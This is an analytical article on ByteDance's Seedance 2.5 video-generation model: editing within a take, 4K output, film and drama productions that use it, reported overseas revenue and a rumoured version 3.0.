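Suppose the lighthouse keeper climbs the last few stairs, lights the lamp and looks out to sea in one 30-second take. The take is good except between seconds 14 and 17, when her hand passes through the lamp's glass. If the director runs the prompt again, the model starts from new noise and generates a different climb, light and expression at the window, so the new take may fix the hand but get the climb wrong. With an edit, the director replaces only those three seconds and keeps the rest.

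The difference grows with the length of the take. Imagine that each five-second stretch has an 80% chance of being good, independently of the others. The chance that all six stretches are good is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

The director would need about 3.8 complete takes on average, or 114 seconds of generated video. Replacing only the bad stretches would cut the average to 37.5 seconds. The 80% figure is invented, and the director would save proportionally less money than footage because ByteDance also charges for uploaded video. Still, without editing, the longer takes in version 2.5 could easily have wasted more footage than the short ones in version 2.0.

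An edit must match the footage before and after it. The keeper's hand must start where it was at second 14, and the lamp must end up burning as it was at second 17. The director can therefore repair the hand, but making the lamp fail to light would mean changing everything that follows. 钛媒体 reports that the timing is accurate to within one second, or 24 frames, which is fairly coarse for film, where editors often move a cut by one or two frames.

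ByteDance Seed says the same method works for sound, which no model in its spring tests could edit in an existing video. A director could then correct one line of dialogue and keep the rest of the take. Version 2.5 can also change the camera's path while keeping the action, which a conventional crew could do only by shooting the scene again. In ByteDance's example, a couple's breakfast stays the same while the camera passes close to the frying pan and rises to look down on the table.

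### Users' complaints about version 2.5

ByteDance says more precise control reduces the cost of repeated generation. Three weeks after the launch, 钛媒体 reported that users were divided. People making short serials thought version 2.5 was too slow and expensive for a production line, while some traditional filmmakers considered its control of light and space a great advance.

Cao Yun's company in Hangzhou had spent half a year on its animated feature and had produced only about 20 minutes of it. She said AI could make a good shot but could hardly guarantee that it would match the dozens before and after it. The new version, 2.5, followed instructions more strictly than version 2.0, which had filled in the gaps in vague descriptions. A user who couldn't specify the camera position, the light and the character's state might therefore get a worse result. Her colleagues, whose performance reviews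 suffered if they wasted computing time, went back to version 2.0 because they could predict what it would do.

This complaint may be encouraging for ByteDance's Hollywood campaign, because a director with a storyboard usually wants the model to follow it, while an employee with no film training benefits from a model that makes some of the choices. The complaint about matching shots is more serious for Hollywood because it applies equally to experienced directors.

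A better model doesn't guarantee a better serial. A small team made the first season of *被裁掉的女孩* ("The Girl Who Was Laid Off") with a more basic tool, and it got more than 300 million plays on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. When the team switched to Seedance 2.5 for the second season, viewers complained that the plot was weaker and the AI look more obvious. 钛媒体 blames pressure to produce episodes faster, which left less time to work on the script and learn the new tool.

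Enthusiasts' figures for wasted takes vary widely. 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*, an opinion column from November, says without giving a source that 20% of takes were usable before version 2.0 and 90% after it. The 90% figure is close to the usable rates in ByteDance's own test, but less than 2% of the clips generated for the opening of *Hell Grind* ended up in the film.

ByteDance admits that version 2.5 still has trouble with the physics of complex motion and with several people interacting. It had listed similar faults in version 2.0.

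### The 4K version

On 22 October, Volcano Engine gave 20 studios and directors trial access to a 4K version of Seedance 2.5, and on 16 November it opened access to API customers generally. According to *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型* (杨, 2026), ByteDance had trained this version further on facial expressions and small movements, and small print on a poster or package in a reference picture is easier to read in the output. The clearer print would address one of version 2.0's admitted weaknesses.

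A filmmaker could already enlarge a 1080p clip with other software, but that software invents the missing detail and may add faults. The 4K version also records colour more finely, using 10 bits per channel instead of the usual 8, which gives 1,024 levels instead of 256. 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026) explains that this reduces visible bands in skies and leaves more room to adjust colours later. However, the colour format is BT.709, the standard for ordinary high-definition television, which covers a narrower range than a cinema projector can show.

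Since 22 September users have also been able to make 480p drafts and turn the best one into a high-resolution final. DoNews quotes ByteDance's estimate that this saves 57% on a five-second 1080p clip that takes four attempts. That is about right for four drafts and one final, since a 480p frame has roughly a fifth as many pixels as a 1080p frame. If the filmmaker needs a second final, the saving falls to about 32%. Cao Yun complained in August that high-resolution versions often differed from the low-resolution tests. The draft mode came later and may have reduced the problem, but ByteDance's estimate is based on the first final always being usable.

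ByteDance also showed a promotional film for the 4K version in more than 20 cinemas in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities. *Hell Grind* had already screened at the Cannes market in May, although DoNews calls the promotional film the first test of finished Seedance footage on the big screen. The promotional film is a rapid series of faces, explosions and animal close-ups, so it can show whether the picture is sharp enough for a cinema but not whether a character looks the same for an hour.

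### Films and television dramas

EconoTimes reported that about 20 productions were testing the 4K version and that a satellite television channel might broadcast one in November, but it did not name any. Most of the names come from DoNews' promotional column of 17 November, which is the only source for the productions it describes.

| Work | What Seedance reportedly did | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
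| *Nightborne*, a 13-minute short by Neill Blomkamp | Generated the film | 2.0 | Kobsik |
| *Young Washington*, a feature by Jon Erwin | Replaced many visual effects, including a river | 2.0 | DoNews |
| *火山高校* ("Volcano High"), a short involving Tom Tykwer | Transforms footage of real actors in a school | 2.5 | DoNews |
| *早春晴朗* ("Clear Early Spring"), a Chinese drama | 918 shots, including a mudslide | 2.0 for the mudslide | DoNews |
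| *小城良方* ("Small-Town Remedy"), a Chinese drama | A seal on a bed, falling snow | 2.5 for the seal | DoNews |

*Young Washington* would be the most important for Hollywood, because it was in American cinemas in July. Erwin reportedly reopened the film two weeks before delivery and remade many of its effects with Seedance. For a scene on the water, the actors performed in a pit dug in Ireland, and Seedance generated the river and spray. Each version of a shot took about eight minutes to generate. If Erwin turned to Seedance only at delivery, he had already filmed in the pit and must have planned to add the river some other way. Seedance would then have replaced conventional effects, although the column presents it as an alternative to filming in dangerous water somewhere cold.

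The column also cites Erwin's series *House of David*, which employs about 600 people a year. He says it might never have started without AI tools. The first season came out in February 2025, before the first Seedance model existed, so Seedance can't have been one of those tools.

Tykwer, the German director of *Run Lola Run*, is helping to make a film of 10 to 12 minutes that appears to be a single take. The team filmed fewer than ten actors in a real school, and Seedance is meant to turn the footage into a school of several hundred pupils with an erupting volcano. At 30 seconds per run, the film requires at least 20 to 24 runs joined without visible seams. The column reports that the team's tests went well but doesn't say how the team handled the joins or whether the film is finished.

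The 918 shots in *早春晴朗* make up 46 minutes of the series, so they average three seconds each, a tenth of the maximum clip length in version 2.5. Many are ordinary, such as the view from a car window. For a campfire scene, the crew lit the actors as if a fire were burning and added the flames afterwards. The mudslide was more ambitious, and the crew prepared conventional effects in case the AI version failed. Such shots also avoid many of a studio's legal concerns, because real actors give the performances and the studio doesn't need to own the rights to background scenery.

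Lu Beike, a Chinese director, explained several of these shots in a livestream on 16 November, the day the 4K API opened. He said that producers now try to keep part of their effects budget until late in production because a better model may appear. Lu has his own business with ByteDance. On 2 December the company's headset unit, PICO, presented an immersive *Three-Body* project that he is directing (Lignel, 2026, *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*).

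ByteDance also subsidises productions. At the Pingyao film festival in September, Volcano Engine announced a programme that offers each project up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in computing time, publicity and technical help. Two dramas from China's state broadcaster, *红色密码* and *峨眉*, were the first to join.

The headset PICO launched in December uses Seedance Space, a model built on version 2.5 that generates 180-degree 3D video. PICO advertises a feature that converts classic films into immersive versions and can put the user in a scene beside the stars. Lignel notes that PICO hasn't explained how it licenses this. The headset is on sale only in China but will reach other countries next year, and the studios that complained about unlicensed characters in February will presumably ask about the licensing.

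### Half the revenue from abroad

On 3 November several Chinese outlets reported that foreign markets provided 50% of Seedance's revenue, after nearly fivefold growth there in six months. TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026) traces the figures to the business news site 36Kr. *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三* (李, 2026) attributes them to a person close to Volcano Engine, and *Seedance海外收入半年近5倍增长，腾讯位列国内客户前三* (吕, 2026) attributes them to industry insiders. None names the source. The outlets may all have heard from the same person, so their agreement adds little evidence.

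Nobody gave an amount in yuan or dollars either, so fivefold growth could mean an increase from $1 million a month to $5 million, or from $20 million to $100 million. The starting point was probably low, because the six months began in early May, less than a month after CapCut released Seedance 2.0 in the United States.

The 50% foreign share of revenue also depends on sales in China. If foreign revenue grew fivefold while Chinese revenue stayed the same, the foreign share would have risen from 17% to 50%. If Chinese revenue was falling, as a person close to ByteDance had suggested in September, the foreign share would have risen even without growth abroad.

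凤凰网's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026) credits the August agreements with the MPA and Disney for the growth. The memorandum may have reassured some companies, but it came more than halfway through the six months. If foreign revenue grew fivefold at a steady rate, it would have been about 2.5 times its starting level by 17 August. For the agreements to explain all the growth, revenue would have had to stay flat until then and almost double every month afterwards.

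The article also places the release of version 2.5 after the memorandum, when it came before. The mistake matters because the new model could explain the growth instead. DoNews' *Seedance2.5* lists a 30 July report that Pika and other foreign platforms would offer version 2.5 from its first day. By 10 August, Higgsfield was promising new subscribers a week of unlimited use once it had the model, according to 钛媒体. Disney's agreement is an even weaker explanation, since it was with TikTok and covered short videos. Monthly foreign revenue from May to November would show whether growth sped up after the memorandum, but ByteDance hasn't published it.

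The reports don't break down the foreign half of revenue by country or industry, so Hollywood's share could be tiny. The only customers they describe are Chinese. Tencent was among the three largest in China by spending and use, and the video site Bilibili was among the ten largest. 钛媒体's *海外收入占比据报达50%，Seedance争夺AI视频的商业入口* argues that the growth will last only if users can reliably fit Seedance into their production budgets. For a film crew, that depends heavily on predicting how many takes will be rejected.

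### The reported plan for version 3.0

Seedance 3.0 may come out in late December 2026, five months after version 2.5. Junie Lau, a filmmaker who works with AI, posted the date on social media on 30 November. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) repeated the claim from Chinese media and said that ByteDance had announced neither a release date nor any features. ByteDance had still not confirmed the plan as of 5 December.
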